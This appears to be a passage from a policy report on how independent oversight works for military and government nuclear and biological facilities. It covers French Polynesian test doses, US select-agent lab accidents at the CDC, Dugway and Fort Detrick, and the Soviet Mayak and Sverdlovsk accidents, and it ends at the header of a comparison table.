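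The civil authority publishes the letters it sends to operators after inspections, which set out what its inspectors found and asked for. The ASND does not appear to publish comparable letters. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how often the delegate refuses an application, how quickly operators correct faults, or whether he has ever halted important military work. The absence of a known reactor accident is reassuring, but the public record is too thin to show whether the delegate's oversight contributed to it.

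### The doses in Polynesia

The dispute over nuclear tests in French Polynesia shows the risk of having the organisation that ran the work also estimate the harm. France carried out 41 atmospheric nuclear tests there between 1966 and 1974, before moving its tests underground. The CEA designed the bombs and helped to measure the fallout.

French officials hid the contamination from nuclear tests in Polynesia from the start. The first test, in July 1966, contaminated the inhabited Gambier Islands. A doctor on a survey ship suggested in a secret report that it might be necessary to understate the figures to keep the population's trust. In July 1974, the cloud from a test called Centaure stayed lower than planned and drifted towards Tahiti, where most Polynesians lived. The authorities had almost two days to warn people but did not.

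For decades the government maintained that the tests had been harmless. In 2006 the defence ministry published a new account based on CEA calculations. It acknowledged that several tests had contaminated inhabited islands, and put the highest doses from the six most significant tests at very roughly 1 to 10 millisieverts. Experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency later endorsed the method, although they relied on data supplied by the French authorities. The delegate at the time, Marcel Jurien de la Gravière, presented the ministry's findings in Polynesia, in effect acting as the state's spokesman although his safety post sounded independent.

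A court case led the ministry to declassify about 2,000 pages in 2013, which let outsiders check the official calculations. Sébastien Philippe, a nuclear security researcher at Princeton, analysed the documents with the news organisation Disclose, which published the results in 2021. In *Radiation Exposures and Compensation of Victims of French Atmospheric Nuclear Tests in Polynesia* (2022), Philippe, Sonya Schoenberger and Nabil Ahmed estimated that the official figures for some of the main tests were too low by a factor of two to ten. One reason was that the CEA had not properly allowed for people drinking rainwater, which collects fallout. They concluded that about 110,000 people, some 90 percent of the population, could have received more than 1 millisievert in a year.

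French law used one millisievert, a small dose, as the threshold for compensation. A Polynesian with one of the listed cancers was presumed to be a victim unless the compensation committee could show that the person's dose had stayed below that threshold. The committee relied on the CEA's estimates, so an error of a factor of two could decide a claim. The total of 110,000 also depends heavily on the estimate for Tahiti, because moving that island from just below the threshold to just above it adds most of the population.

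The CEA rejected the new figures, and in 2022 it published 5,000 copies of a booklet defending its own estimates and questioning the critics' expertise. Disclose, *Le Monde* and *The Guardian* reported in 2025 that the CEA had spent about €90,000 on the booklet and a trip to promote it in Polynesia. In a separate 2023 study, Florent de Vathaire and colleagues estimated that the tests had caused about 2 percent of thyroid cancer cases in Polynesia, with a plausible range from under 1 to nearly 8 percent. Many people could have been exposed above the legal threshold even if the tests caused fairly few extra cancers.

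A parliamentary inquiry reported in June 2025, with 45 recommendations from its rapporteur, the Polynesian deputy Mereana Reid Arbelot. It found that the state had failed to protect and inform the population, and called for an official apology and wider access to the archives. It also called for abolishing the 1 millisievert threshold, because the surviving measurements were too uncertain to prove that a given person's dose had been lower. During the inquiry, the ASNR, by then the civil regulator, acknowledged uncertainties in the CEA's calculations. The defence delegate, not the ASNR, was still responsible for the test sites.

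## US government laboratories under the Federal Select Agent Program

American military laboratories need a permit from civilian regulators to work with anthrax, and the regulators can revoke it. No outside body has comparable power over an American nuclear weapons plant. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which issues the permits. Both agencies also own laboratories that need permits, so the program is an outside regulator for the Army but only an internal one for the CDC.

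### Who needs a permit

A select agent is a pathogen or toxin that the government restricts because it could severely harm people, animals or plants. The Federal Select Agent Program's list has 63 entries, including the anthrax bacterium, the smallpox and foot-and-mouth viruses, and the toxin ricin. Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer one must register. Exemptions are mainly for clinical and diagnostic laboratories and certain authorised products, so a military laboratory has to register just as a university does.

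Congress built the program in response to crimes. In 1996, after a man obtained plague bacteria by mail order, it required safeguards on transfers of such agents. In 2002, after letters containing anthrax killed five people in the autumn of 2001, it extended the controls to possession and use. The FBI later concluded that a scientist at the Army's infectious disease institute had sent the letters, but he died before prosecutors could charge him.

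The CDC regulates agents that threaten people, and APHIS regulates those that threaten animals or plants. A laboratory that works with an agent dangerous to both people and animals, such as the anthrax bacterium, may register with either. In 2024 the program had 230 registered organisations, 84 percent of them with the CDC.

According to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), the FBI checks the people who will have access to select agents, and inspectors visit a laboratory before the program registers it for up to three years. Inspectors return at least once before renewal, and aim to visit the highest-security laboratories every year. They may arrive unannounced. One or two inspectors take a day to inspect a small laboratory, and ten can take a couple of weeks to inspect a large complex. In 2017 the CDC had 51 inspector posts, seven of them vacant, and APHIS had 11.

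The program can impose a corrective plan on a laboratory that breaks the rules, or suspend or revoke its registration. It can also refer the case to investigators who can fine the laboratory up to $500,000 for each violation, or to the FBI if it suspects a crime.

In practice, nobody fines federal laboratories. The inspector general of the health department, which includes the CDC, has decided against it because the money would stay within the government and he considers other measures more effective. The British make much the same argument for sparing the Crown. The Department of Agriculture told GAO that it would consider fining a federal laboratory, but as of 2017 it had never done so. From 2003 to 2016, the program suspended or revoked ten registrations, only one of which belonged to a federal laboratory.

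### How the two agencies inspect each other

In 2012 the CDC and APHIS agreed that APHIS would lead all inspections of CDC laboratories. In March 2015 they added that the CDC would lead inspections of Department of Agriculture laboratories. Later that year, APHIS led at least three inspections of its own department's laboratories, including one that APHIS owned. Its officials told GAO that they had overlooked the new rule.

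Even when the agencies followed the agreement, it did not fully separate inspectors from the colleagues they inspected. APHIS inspectors are mostly veterinary specialists, and some said they depended on CDC inspectors to fill gaps in their knowledge. CDC inspectors therefore still took part in inspections of CDC laboratories, though they did not lead them. The agreement also left the CDC in charge of inspecting other laboratories in the health department, such as those of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). CDC officials saw no conflict of interest in that.

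### The CDC's accidents of 2014

In June 2014 a CDC laboratory in Atlanta was testing a faster way to identify anthrax. The machine for the test was in less secure laboratories, so a scientist first had to kill the bacteria. The scientist used a chemical treatment that another CDC team had used on *Brucella*, which does not form spores. Anthrax forms spores, which are much harder to kill. After ten minutes of treatment, the scientist put some of the material on culture plates, saw nothing grow in 24 hours, and took the rest to the less secure laboratories.

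The CDC discovered the mistake by luck. The scientist had planned to sterilise the plates and throw them away, but had trouble opening the steriliser door and put them back in the incubator. A week later a colleague found anthrax growing on one. The agency's report, CDC (2014), acknowledges that nobody would have discovered the accident if the door had opened.

In *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, his testimony to Congress, CDC director Thomas Frieden said that the agency recommended antibiotics for 81 staff. It later decided that only about half could have been exposed, and nobody fell ill. The risk was probably very small, because the material that left the secure laboratory had spent 24 hours in the chemicals. In a later test of that longer treatment, 50,000 spores produced only four colonies.

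The main cause was that no senior scientist had approved a written plan for the experiment. Published papers recommended filtering anthrax samples to remove spores, and the laboratory could have used a harmless strain. The laboratory had also sent out live anthrax by mistake in 2006. The rules it adopted in response covered only DNA samples, and this experiment used proteins.

The CDC closed the laboratory on June 16. APHIS investigated for two weeks and reinforced the closure on July 8, when the laboratory had already been shut for three weeks. Its inspectors found problems that the CDC's account had left out. These included expired disinfectant and keys left in supposedly locked refrigerators that held anthrax, according to *U.S. inspectors find further anthrax violations, mishandling* (Begley and Morgan, 2014). AVMA's *Surveillance, diagnostics unaffected by lab closures* (2014) reports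 that the closure also stopped the laboratory from supplying test materials that state laboratories would need in a biological or chemical emergency.

The second accident happened in January, but the CDC's leaders heard about it only in July. A scientist was growing two kinds of bird flu on the same day, a mild H9N2 strain and the H5N1 strain, which is often fatal in people. With proper cleaning between the two, the work would have taken at least 90 minutes. Door records show that the scientist finished in 51 minutes, including a shower, and the scientist admitted rushing to get to a noon meeting. Some H5N1 got into the H9N2 sample. In March the CDC sent the mixture to a Department of Agriculture poultry laboratory.

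The poultry laboratory found the contamination when its chickens died, which H9N2 should not have caused. It told the CDC team on May 23. The team's leader confirmed the finding but did not report it, reasoning that the virus had never left a secure laboratory. Another CDC team using the same stock learned of the contamination a month later, after asking about its own odd results. The agency's senior leaders learned of it on July 9. CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014) found no known human exposures, because everyone who handled the virus had worked under the precautions that H5N1 requires. It attributed the delay to poor judgment and to the regulator's guidance, which did not clearly require laboratories to report an unauthorised transfer.

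Frieden told Congress that the CDC had dealt with earlier accidents one by one without addressing the broader pattern. He stopped all transfers of biological material out of the CDC's high-security laboratories until the agency had reviewed each laboratory. That December, a CDC laboratory nevertheless moved samples that may have contained live Ebola virus to a less secure room. The technician who handled them did not fall ill.

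### Smallpox in a storage room

On July 1, 2014, FDA staff were clearing a cold storage room on the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland, before a move. They found boxes of glass vials, and six of the vials held freeze-dried smallpox virus from the 1950s. By international agreement, only two laboratories in the world may keep smallpox, one at the CDC in Atlanta and the other in Russia. The vials were still sealed, and the authorities found no evidence that anyone had been exposed. The CDC was able to grow virus from at least two of the vials.

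The program's inspectors had little chance of finding the vials because they work from the lists of agents that laboratories register. Nobody had registered these vials, and probably nobody alive knew about them. The government then searched more than eight million stored samples. CDC records show that at least 45 vials of unregistered select agents, including anthrax and plague bacteria, turned up in the agency's own laboratories that September.

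### Sanctions the CDC did not disclose

The CDC published long and fairly frank reports on its 2014 accidents, but it was much less open about the actions the program had taken against CDC laboratories over the years. The program does not publish the names of registered laboratories or details of their violations, and the law exempts much of this information from freedom of information requests.

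In May 2016, after USA Today had won an appeal for some of the records, the CDC acknowledged that the program had referred CDC laboratories for possible enforcement action six times and had once suspended a CDC laboratory's permit, over work with Japanese encephalitis virus. Withholding the locations of dangerous pathogens had a security purpose, but it is harder to see how an attacker could use the number of times the CDC had broken the rules.

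The program may also have been more lenient with laboratories in its own department. GAO found that it referred several laboratories to the inspector general for failing to kill pathogens before transferring them, but did not refer health department laboratories over two such incidents in 2014. GAO did not allege favouritism, and carelessness could also explain the difference, because the program had no written criteria for referrals at the time. But without criteria, the program could not easily show that it had treated its own department's laboratories like the others.

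### Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in the Utah desert, grows anthrax to help the military develop detectors and protective equipment. Companies and other laboratories need anthrax samples to test their products, and Dugway supplied them with spores that it had treated with gamma radiation to kill them. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found that its sample was alive. The Defense Department eventually determined that Dugway had sent live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories around the world over 12 years. Nobody became ill, although 22 people at an American air base in South Korea took precautionary treatment. A failure of containment can be much worse; an accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet military plant in 1979 killed dozens of people.

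Dugway's staff tested only a small part of each batch after irradiating it, and they tested it so soon that damaged spores might not yet have recovered enough to grow. When the Defense Department retested the batches that Dugway still had, about half contained live spores. The department's July 2015 review also found that nobody had set a common standard for killing anthrax with radiation, so each military laboratory used its own method.

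The program inspected Dugway throughout this period, and the military had its own inspectors, but none of them discovered the problem, largely because of what they were checking. The program's inspectors spent much of their time on security. They counted vials, compared them with inventories and reviewed personnel records, checking that a "Rob" in one document was the "Robert" in another. The program told GAO that it did not verify that laboratory procedures worked, because that was each laboratory's responsibility. Killed anthrax is not a select agent, so once Dugway declared a batch dead, it was no longer in the inventories that inspectors checked.

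The inspectors could therefore have found Dugway's paperwork in order while its method was failing. To detect the failure, they would have needed to ask for evidence that the radiation dose killed every spore, or to have samples tested elsewhere. A more independent agency using the same checklist would probably have missed the failure too.

The program also had earlier warnings, as the CDC had made the same kind of mistake in 2006 and 2014. In a 2016 review, GAO found 21 incidents from 2003 to 2015 in which laboratories had not fully killed a pathogen. The program had not initially identified 11 of these incidents. In January 2017, it began requiring laboratories to validate their methods for killing pathogens.

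The Army's leaders stopped more work than the regulator did. In September 2015 the Secretary of the Army suspended work with select agents at nine Defense Department laboratories while the laboratories reviewed their safety. That December, an Army investigation concluded that no single person or mistake had caused the shipments, but it criticised complacency among Dugway's leaders and identified 12 people for possible discipline.

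### Fort Detrick

The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, studies some of the deadliest known pathogens to develop vaccines and treatments. It has about 900 staff and is one of the few American laboratories equipped to handle Ebola. In July 2019 the CDC ordered it to stop all work with select agents and suspended its registration.

The trouble started in May 2018, when a storm flooded and wrecked the steam plant that sterilised the institute's waste water. The institute switched to a chemical system, which was more complicated to run and leaked, although the Army said that no dangerous material had escaped from the site. CDC inspectors visited in June 2019 and had concerns about both the new system and how staff worked. According to findings that local journalists later obtained, one worker had repeatedly leaned into a room without breathing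 protection while colleagues were working on an infected monkey, and someone had propped open a door while taking out hazardous waste. The inspectors concluded that failures to follow the institute's own containment procedures were widespread.

These faults were easier to discover than Dugway's, because an inspector can see someone prop open a door but cannot see whether a spore is dead. Many of the program's inspectors also have doctorates in microbiology, and by 2019 the program had learned from Dugway to pay more attention to safety.

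Research on Ebola, plague and other diseases stopped in July, resumed on a limited scale in November and returned to normal only at the end of March 2020. By then the covid pandemic had begun and the country needed its infectious disease laboratories. The new coronavirus was not a select agent, so the suspension did not by itself bar the institute from studying it. Neither the Army nor the CDC seems to have published an estimate of the suspension's total cost.

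The CDC at first gave few details about the halt, citing national security. Chinese officials later used the unexplained closure to suggest that the coronavirus had come from Fort Detrick, for which there is no good evidence. The inspection findings were embarrassing but fairly ordinary, and publishing them early would have made such theories harder to promote.

This is the clearest American example of a civilian regulator stopping important military work over safety. The institute had a national security mission and a powerful parent department, but the CDC still kept it closed or restricted for eight months. The law gave the CDC authority over the permit, and the Army had no formal right to overrule the suspension. The CDC also had little to lose, because the halt did not delay its own research or use its budget. It is less clear that the program would have closed one of the CDC's own major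 laboratories for as long.

### GAO's findings and the agencies' reply

In 2017, GAO found shortcomings in the program on all five criteria that it had previously used for nuclear safety and offshore drilling: independence, ability to perform reviews, technical expertise, transparency and power to enforce.

GAO acknowledged that the agencies had made changes to increase independence. In 2003 the CDC moved its part of the program into an office with no registered laboratories, and APHIS later had its program director report directly to the head of the agency, though it had not put this arrangement in writing. But the agencies had usually acted only after outsiders complained, and they had never formally assessed the risks of their own structure. CDC officials said that an agency-wide risk review had not found structural independence to be a key concern, but in that review the CDC was judging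 its own independence.

GAO also found that the program was overstretched. In 2016, about 27 percent of the CDC's inspection reports missed a 30-day target, and one took 224 working days. APHIS had assigned a security specialist to inspect ventilation systems, which keep pathogens from escaping. One laboratory said it lost a grant because the program took more than a year to approve a change to its registration.

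The agencies accepted all 11 of GAO's recommendations, and GAO has since closed them all as implemented. In December 2017 the agencies adopted a joint procedure under which both check who is leading an inspection before and after it takes place. They also commissioned an outside review of the program's independence, which produced eight further recommendations in 2019. A senior official said that an independent board would reassess the risks regularly. The agencies now schedule inspections partly by risk, based on each laboratory's size, agents and past violations.

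These reforms made the existing system work more as its designers intended. The program stayed within the agencies whose laboratories it inspects, and GAO had not asked for it to be moved. *U.S. needs to improve oversight of labs handling dangerous pathogens*, a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News, noted that only Congress could create an independent agency.

### Proposals for a separate agency

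GAO suggested in 2009 that a single body should determine how many high-containment laboratories the country needs, what combined risks they pose and what oversight they require. More recently, biosafety specialists, including David Gillum and Rebecca Moritz, have proposed a national biosafety and biosecurity agency. It would bring together duties that several departments now share and would not run laboratories itself.

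Britain already has something similar. Its Health and Safety Executive began to oversee laboratories after smallpox escaped from one in Birmingham in 1978 and killed a woman. The agriculture department continued to oversee work on animal diseases until foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a laboratory site in 2007. The Executive took over inspecting that work in 2008 and licensing it in 2015. The table compares the two systems as GAO found them in 2017.

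| | US Select Agent Program | British Health and Safety Executive |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Inside two agencies that own registered laboratories | Separate agency that owns none of the laboratories it regulates |
| Pathogens covered | 66 listed agents and toxins | All those that could endanger people, and regulated animal pathogens |
| Main concern | Theft and misuse | Accidents, with a counter-terrorism office handling security |
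| Information published | Totals and general lessons | Licences, enforcement actions and prosecutions, except sensitive details |
| Penalties for government laboratories | Suspension is possible, but no fines so far | Can stop work, but cannot fine or prosecute Crown bodies |

The difference in coverage may matter as much as the difference in independence. For example, the American program does not regulate West Nile virus, even when scientists handle it in a high-containment laboratory, because the virus is not on the program's list. The focus on theft also looks dated. Laboratories reported no thefts from 2003, when reporting began, to 2017, while accidents kept happening. Experts told GAO that counting vials would not stop a thief, because someone could take a little from a vial and grow more.

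Defenders of the current arrangement told GAO that it lets inspectors consult CDC scientists about unfamiliar techniques and lets the program borrow money and administrative staff from its parent agencies. They also said the program can respond to emergencies quickly, as it did when it had to trace Dugway's shipments. APHIS officials added that Congress had created the program to prevent terrorism, and that the program might neglect that task if it shifted too far towards safety.

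The concern about expertise is valid, but a separate agency could still consult CDC scientists, as the British regulator consults outside committees. Money is a more serious problem. A small new agency would depend on Congress for its whole budget and perhaps on the Senate for its leaders, and the Board's loss of its quorum shows how such dependence can disable an agency. Moving the program would also distract its inspectors for a year or two.

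The record moderately supports the proposal. An independent agency would have had more reason to disclose the sanctions on CDC laboratories and to refer the 2014 accidents for enforcement. It probably would not have found the smallpox vials, and it would have discovered Dugway's failure only if it had also inspected differently. A smaller change would be to keep the program where it is but have an outside body inspect CDC and Department of Agriculture laboratories. Switzerland did something similar when it permanently transferred inspections of one laboratory to another jurisdiction because the laboratory and its regulator were in the same hierarchy.

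### Later changes

Recent political debate has mostly been about which experiments the government should fund rather than who inspects its laboratories. On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It ended federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research (work that makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible) in China, Iran and other countries where the government considers oversight inadequate. It also paused such research in the United States until the White House science office wrote a new policy with stronger independent oversight. The office missed its 120-day deadline in September 2025.

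The order did not move the Select Agent Program or change who inspects federal laboratories. Its main penalty is that an institution that breaks the new rules can lose federal research grants for up to five years. This would be a severe threat to a university, but it would be less effective against a government laboratory, which gets most of its money through its department's budget.

Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act would go further by creating an independent board that would have to approve high-risk biological research before agencies could fund it. A Senate committee approved a version of the bill in 2024. The board would license research proposals but would not visit laboratories. Even a careful review of Dugway's research plans would not have revealed that its radiation treatment left spores alive.

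In the most prominent recent closure of a government laboratory, the NIH halted work in April 2025 at its own high-containment facility at Fort Detrick, which is separate from the Army institute. Officials cited safety problems, and Wired reported that one worker had poked a hole in another's protective equipment. Inspectors who visit every year or so are unlikely to witness such an incident, so the program depends on laboratories to report it.

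## Soviet accidents with no outside overseer

No outside licensing regulator or advisory board could inspect the Soviet Union's plutonium works and germ laboratories, and no court, newspaper or elected council could make them explain an accident. Two of their accidents eventually became well known abroad, an explosion of nuclear waste in 1957 and a release of anthrax in 1979. The government hid the first for almost 32 years and gave a false explanation of the second for more than a decade.

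### The waste tank at Mayak

Mayak, in the Ural Mountains, made the plutonium for the first Soviet atomic bomb. It belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, whose name disguised its work on nuclear weapons. The site did not appear on Soviet maps until 1989, according to *Radioactive Contamination at Chelyabinsk-65, Russia* (Cochran, Norris and Suokko, 1993).

The plant had harmed its neighbours well before the explosion. From 1949 it discharged highly radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river. Many of the 28,000 people living along the river relied on it for drinking water, and nobody warned them. After a survey in 1951 found severe contamination, managers diverted the waste into a lake, and from 1953 they stored some of it in steel tanks inside a buried concrete vault.

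Radioactive decay heats such waste, so water had to flow around the tanks constantly. Some of the monitoring instruments failed, and the radiation was too strong for anyone to repair them. As liquid evaporated, the tanks rose and broke the seals on their pipes, which contaminated the cooling water. The plant could not treat enough of this water, so the operators began cooling the tanks only periodically. Cooling then failed altogether in one of the tanks they could not monitor. The waste dried out, leaving a mixture of acetate, which burns, and nitrate, which supplies oxygen. On September 29, 1957, at about 350°C, the mixture exploded with the force of 70 to 100 tons of TNT and threw a metre-thick concrete lid 25 metres.

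The operators knew that they could not read their instruments. An inspector could have objected to this without knowing any weapons secrets, but there was no inspector. *Experience in Eliminating the Consequences of the 1957 Accident* (Batorshin and Mokrov, 2013), an account from Mayak's present operator, describes how workers restored cooling and monitoring after the explosion. They spread clean soil as a shield and drilled new holes for water pipes and temperature sensors, which took two to three months. Similar repairs might have been possible before the explosion, although they would probably have interrupted plutonium production during an arms race.

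The tank held about 20 million curies of radioactive material. Roughly 90 percent of it fell close to the tank, and the wind carried the other 2 million curies north-east along a track about 300 km (190 miles) long. About 270,000 people lived in the contaminated area.

Officials did not evacuate the three worst-hit villages, home to about 1,100 people, until 7 to 10 days after the explosion. The next evacuations began about eight months after the explosion. Until then, the remaining villagers lived partly on contaminated food, including that autumn's harvest. The only laboratory in the two nearest regions that could test food for radioactivity belonged to Mayak. In the first two years, officials withdrew food and fodder equal to just 2 or 3 percent of a year's supply. Some residents kept using pasture inside the closed zone, partly because nobody had officially told them about the contamination.

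Batorshin and Mokrov nevertheless call the evacuation prompt and credit the authorities with preventing panic. They put the number of people resettled at 12,763, while Cochran and colleagues put it at about 10,700. They say nobody developed radiation sickness, even though some clean-up workers received 60 to 120 rem over 1957 and 1958, when the limit was 15 rem a year. Their claim about radiation sickness may be true, but outsiders could not check it at the time. Researchers who later followed about 21,400 exposed residents found a higher risk of solid cancers.

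After the tank repairs, Mayak continued to discharge waste into the lake, which had no outlet. In 1967, after a dry winter and a hot summer, the water receded and wind blew radioactive dust from the lake bed over an area where about 41,000 people lived.

### How the explosion became known abroad

Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in London, gave the first public account in the West. His magazine article about Soviet scientists who opposed their government, *Two decades of dissidence* (Medvedev, 1976), described the explosion almost in passing. He assumed that Western experts already knew about it, but they either did not know or would not say so. Sir John Hill, head of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, called the story "a figment of the imagination". His organisation had run Windscale, where the reactor fire broke out less than two weeks after the Mayak explosion.

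Medvedev then searched Soviet scientific journals for evidence. He found papers on radioactive strontium in lakes, soil and wild animals across far more land than any deliberate experiment could have contaminated. The papers did not name the place, but he worked out that it was near Mayak. Lev Tumerman, another émigré scientist, supported him with an eyewitness account of the area.

Medvedev was right about the main point but wrong about much else. He dated the explosion to 1958, blamed nuclear reactions in buried waste, and said that hundreds had died. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency later concluded that there were no immediate casualties. Medvedev was working from memory and hearsay, and his mistakes made it easier for officials to dismiss him.

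The CIA had its own information about the accident. In November 1977 an American campaign group obtained some of the agency's files and accused it of nearly 20 years of silence, according to NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*. An article on the Environment & Society Portal, an environmental history website, says that the agency had a clear picture of the accident by 1960, and that the files stayed secret to protect the nuclear industry and avoid questions about safety at Hanford.

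*The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), an internal CIA memorandum, supports only part of this. It advised against publishing an unclassified account because doing so might draw the agency into the American debate over nuclear power and waste. But it also called a massive explosion in a waste store "a scientifically incredible event", so the agency seems to have known that something had happened without understanding what. Files released by the NRC (2021) include a 1978 reply to one of its commissioners about the "possible occurrence" of a waste explosion. In 1982, two Los Alamos scientists still called the disaster "alleged".

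The Soviet government admitted the 1957 accident in June 1989. A deputy minister said that a chemical explosion had forced the urgent evacuation of more than 10,000 people but caused no casualties. The official news agency said the government had kept the accident secret because the plant was military, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*. Most of the evacuations began eight months after the explosion, though the minister had called them urgent.

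The long silence may have mattered to engineers elsewhere, such as those at Hanford, which also stored plutonium waste in underground tanks. They needed to know that dried nitrate waste could explode. An employee of Hanford's contractor visited Mayak with an official delegation in June 1990 and briefed an American nuclear safety committee that October, 33 years after the explosion. Kabakchi, Putilov and Nazin (1995), Russian scientists who modelled the explosion, call major accidents a unique source of information for designing safer plants in *Data Analysis and Physicochemical Modeling of the Radiation Accident*. Chemists could have worked out the danger without the Soviet evidence, but the CIA memorandum shows that informed people could easily rule it out.

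### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals, began to fall ill with fever, coughing and difficulty breathing. Many died within days. A military microbiology facility called Compound 19 stood upwind. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing or producing germ weapons, so a release of weapons anthrax would have exposed a treaty violation as well as an accident.

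Reports of an epidemic reached the Western press early in 1980. American officials blamed the military facility. Soviet officials said people had caught anthrax from infected livestock, mostly by eating contaminated meat. In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented detailed figures in the United States. They reported 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 skin, and 64 deaths, all from the intestinal form.

The meat story was persuasive partly because some of it was true. Anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before 1917, and sheep and cattle south of the city did die of it that April. Some respected observers also took the story seriously. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had good reason to distrust American accusations about secret weapons. He had helped to show that "yellow rain", which the Reagan administration described as a toxin weapon in Southeast Asia, was bee excrement.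 Medvedev (1980), in *Russian germ war fiasco*, also questioned whether a military accident was to blame.

Meselson and three future colleagues attended the 1988 presentations. They later acknowledged that the visitors' case had seemed plausible, though they had wanted more evidence. The newsletter that printed Meselson's *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that September also called on both countries to open their declared biological defence laboratories to each other's scientists. Meselson kept asking for permission to visit Sverdlovsk, and he and his team went in 1992 and 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The team included Olga Yampolskaya, who had treated victims in intensive care in 1979.

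### Mapping the cases against the wind

In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) tried to determine where the victims had been when they were exposed.

1. They reconstructed the list of victims. Local medical officials said that the KGB, the security service, had confiscated the hospital and public health records. But the Russian government had used KGB files to list 68 dead people whose families were due compensation. The team checked this list against gravestones, hospital lists, notes from 42 autopsies and interviews with families. They excluded three people whose tissue did not support the diagnosis and added one unidentified man, which gave 66 deaths. They also found 11 survivors.
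2. They narrowed down the time of exposure. Nine patients neither lived nor regularly worked in the affected part of the city, but five of these nine had attended classes for army reservists at a base next to Compound 19. The classes began on the morning of Monday, April 2, and the men went home every evening. The first known patient fell ill on April 4.
3. They mapped where people had probably been during the day that week. They placed most workers at their workplaces, reservists at the base, and pensioners and night workers at home. They had enough information to place 66 of the 77 patients. Of these, 57 fell in a narrow strip about 4 km (2.5 miles) long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three others worked elsewhere but lived in the strip.
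4. They traced the animal deaths. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages, all of them on an extension of the same line and the farthest about 50 km (31 miles) from the compound. The first confirmed animal deaths were on April 5.
5. They checked weather records from the city's airport. Between the reservists' arrival and the first human illness, the wind blew along the line only on April 2. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2 percent of readings showed wind from that direction.
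6. They calculated how a cloud of spores would have spread in that weather. The model produced a long, narrow plume that matched the pattern of cases. Depending on how many spores it takes to kill a person, the facility had released somewhere between a few milligrams and nearly a gram.

Contaminated meat could not easily explain why the cases lined up with the wind on a single day, because it would have made people ill wherever they bought or ate it. Autopsies provided separate evidence by showing that the victims had inhaled the spores, as Meselson (1993) reported in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*.

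The head of a Russian government committee objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused many more anthrax cases nearby than farther away. Meselson and colleagues replied that a cloud widens as it travels. Between 0.3 and 3 km from the source, the calculated dose at the centre of the plume fell 40-fold, but the total dose across its width fell only fourfold. They could not explain why nobody under 24 fell ill, and they did not interview anyone in Compound 19. According to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*, Meselson called the findings "definitive proof", which seems fair as a description of the evidence on the outbreak's source.

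The study could not establish what had gone wrong inside the facility. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a later review, workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines then ran for several hours. The review also cites much higher death tolls, from about 105 to 1,000. The study team's count is better documented, and the team thought the compensation list might include nearly everyone who died.

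### What the doctors did not know

Ambulance crews at first took patients to whichever hospital normally served them. Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax on April 11, nine days after the release, by which time at least 14 people had died. A warning from Compound 19 on April 2 would have told doctors which disease to look for before anyone fell ill.

The authorities then focused much of their effort on food. They warned people about uninspected meat and burned meat from vehicles entering the city from the south. Medical teams gave preventive antibiotics to patients' households, which made sense if families had eaten the same contaminated food. But 18 of the known patients worked at one ceramics factory in the path of the plume, and their colleagues had breathed the same air. Anthrax spores can survive in the lungs for weeks before causing illness. According to the team's case list, at least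 27 of the 66 people who died fell ill on April 12 or later, after the laboratory had identified the disease. Nobody can say how many of them antibiotics would have saved, but if health officials had known about the plume, they could have offered the drugs to everyone in its path.

The response did some good. From mid-April, clinics vaccinated about 80 percent of the 59,000 people they considered eligible in the district where most patients lived. Fire crews also washed buildings and trees there. This would have done little about contaminated meat, so someone may have suspected that the disease had spread through the air. The military took little or no part in the public health work.

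Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional party chief in 1979, became Russia's president in 1991. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted him as saying the KGB had admitted that military work caused the outbreak. He gave no details, and a senior Russian official soon cast doubt on the admission.

### How much oversight would have changed

At both sites, secrecy kept information from people who could have used it, and no outside body had the right to obtain it or a duty to pass it on. But the two accidents cannot show how much safer an overseer would have made the sites, because the Soviet Union differed from the United States, Britain and France in much besides oversight. It had a censored press, courts that would not challenge the security services, and a ruling party that could suppress almost any complaint. At Sverdlovsk, the government could hardly have let in an independent inspector without revealing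 an illegal weapons program.

Western governments also hid releases. Hanford's neighbours waited about four decades to learn about the radioactive iodine, and British officials kept quiet about the polonium from Windscale. Both sites supervised themselves at the time, which is consistent with outside oversight being helpful. But both were also in countries where residents, journalists and legislators could eventually force governments to disclose some of the facts, so oversight was not the only thing that mattered.

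An overseer would probably have had its best chance of preventing an accident at Mayak, where the instruments were visibly broken for a long time. Even there, an adviser without the power to stop work might have been overruled to keep plutonium production on schedule. At Sverdlovsk, an annual inspection would have been unlikely to catch a filter that was missing for a few hours, just as inspectors at Dugway missed live anthrax for 12 years. An outside body could have done more after the release, if the law had required Compound 19 to report it and the overseer to alert the hospitals.

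## What the cases share and where they differ

The table applies the six questions about an overseer to six American, British and French arrangements as they stood in the summer of 2026. It also covers the Soviet sites, which had no overseer.

| Overseer | Who appoints and removes it? | What may it see? | What can it stop? | Does it have its own experts? | What does it publish? | Who can starve it? |
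|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
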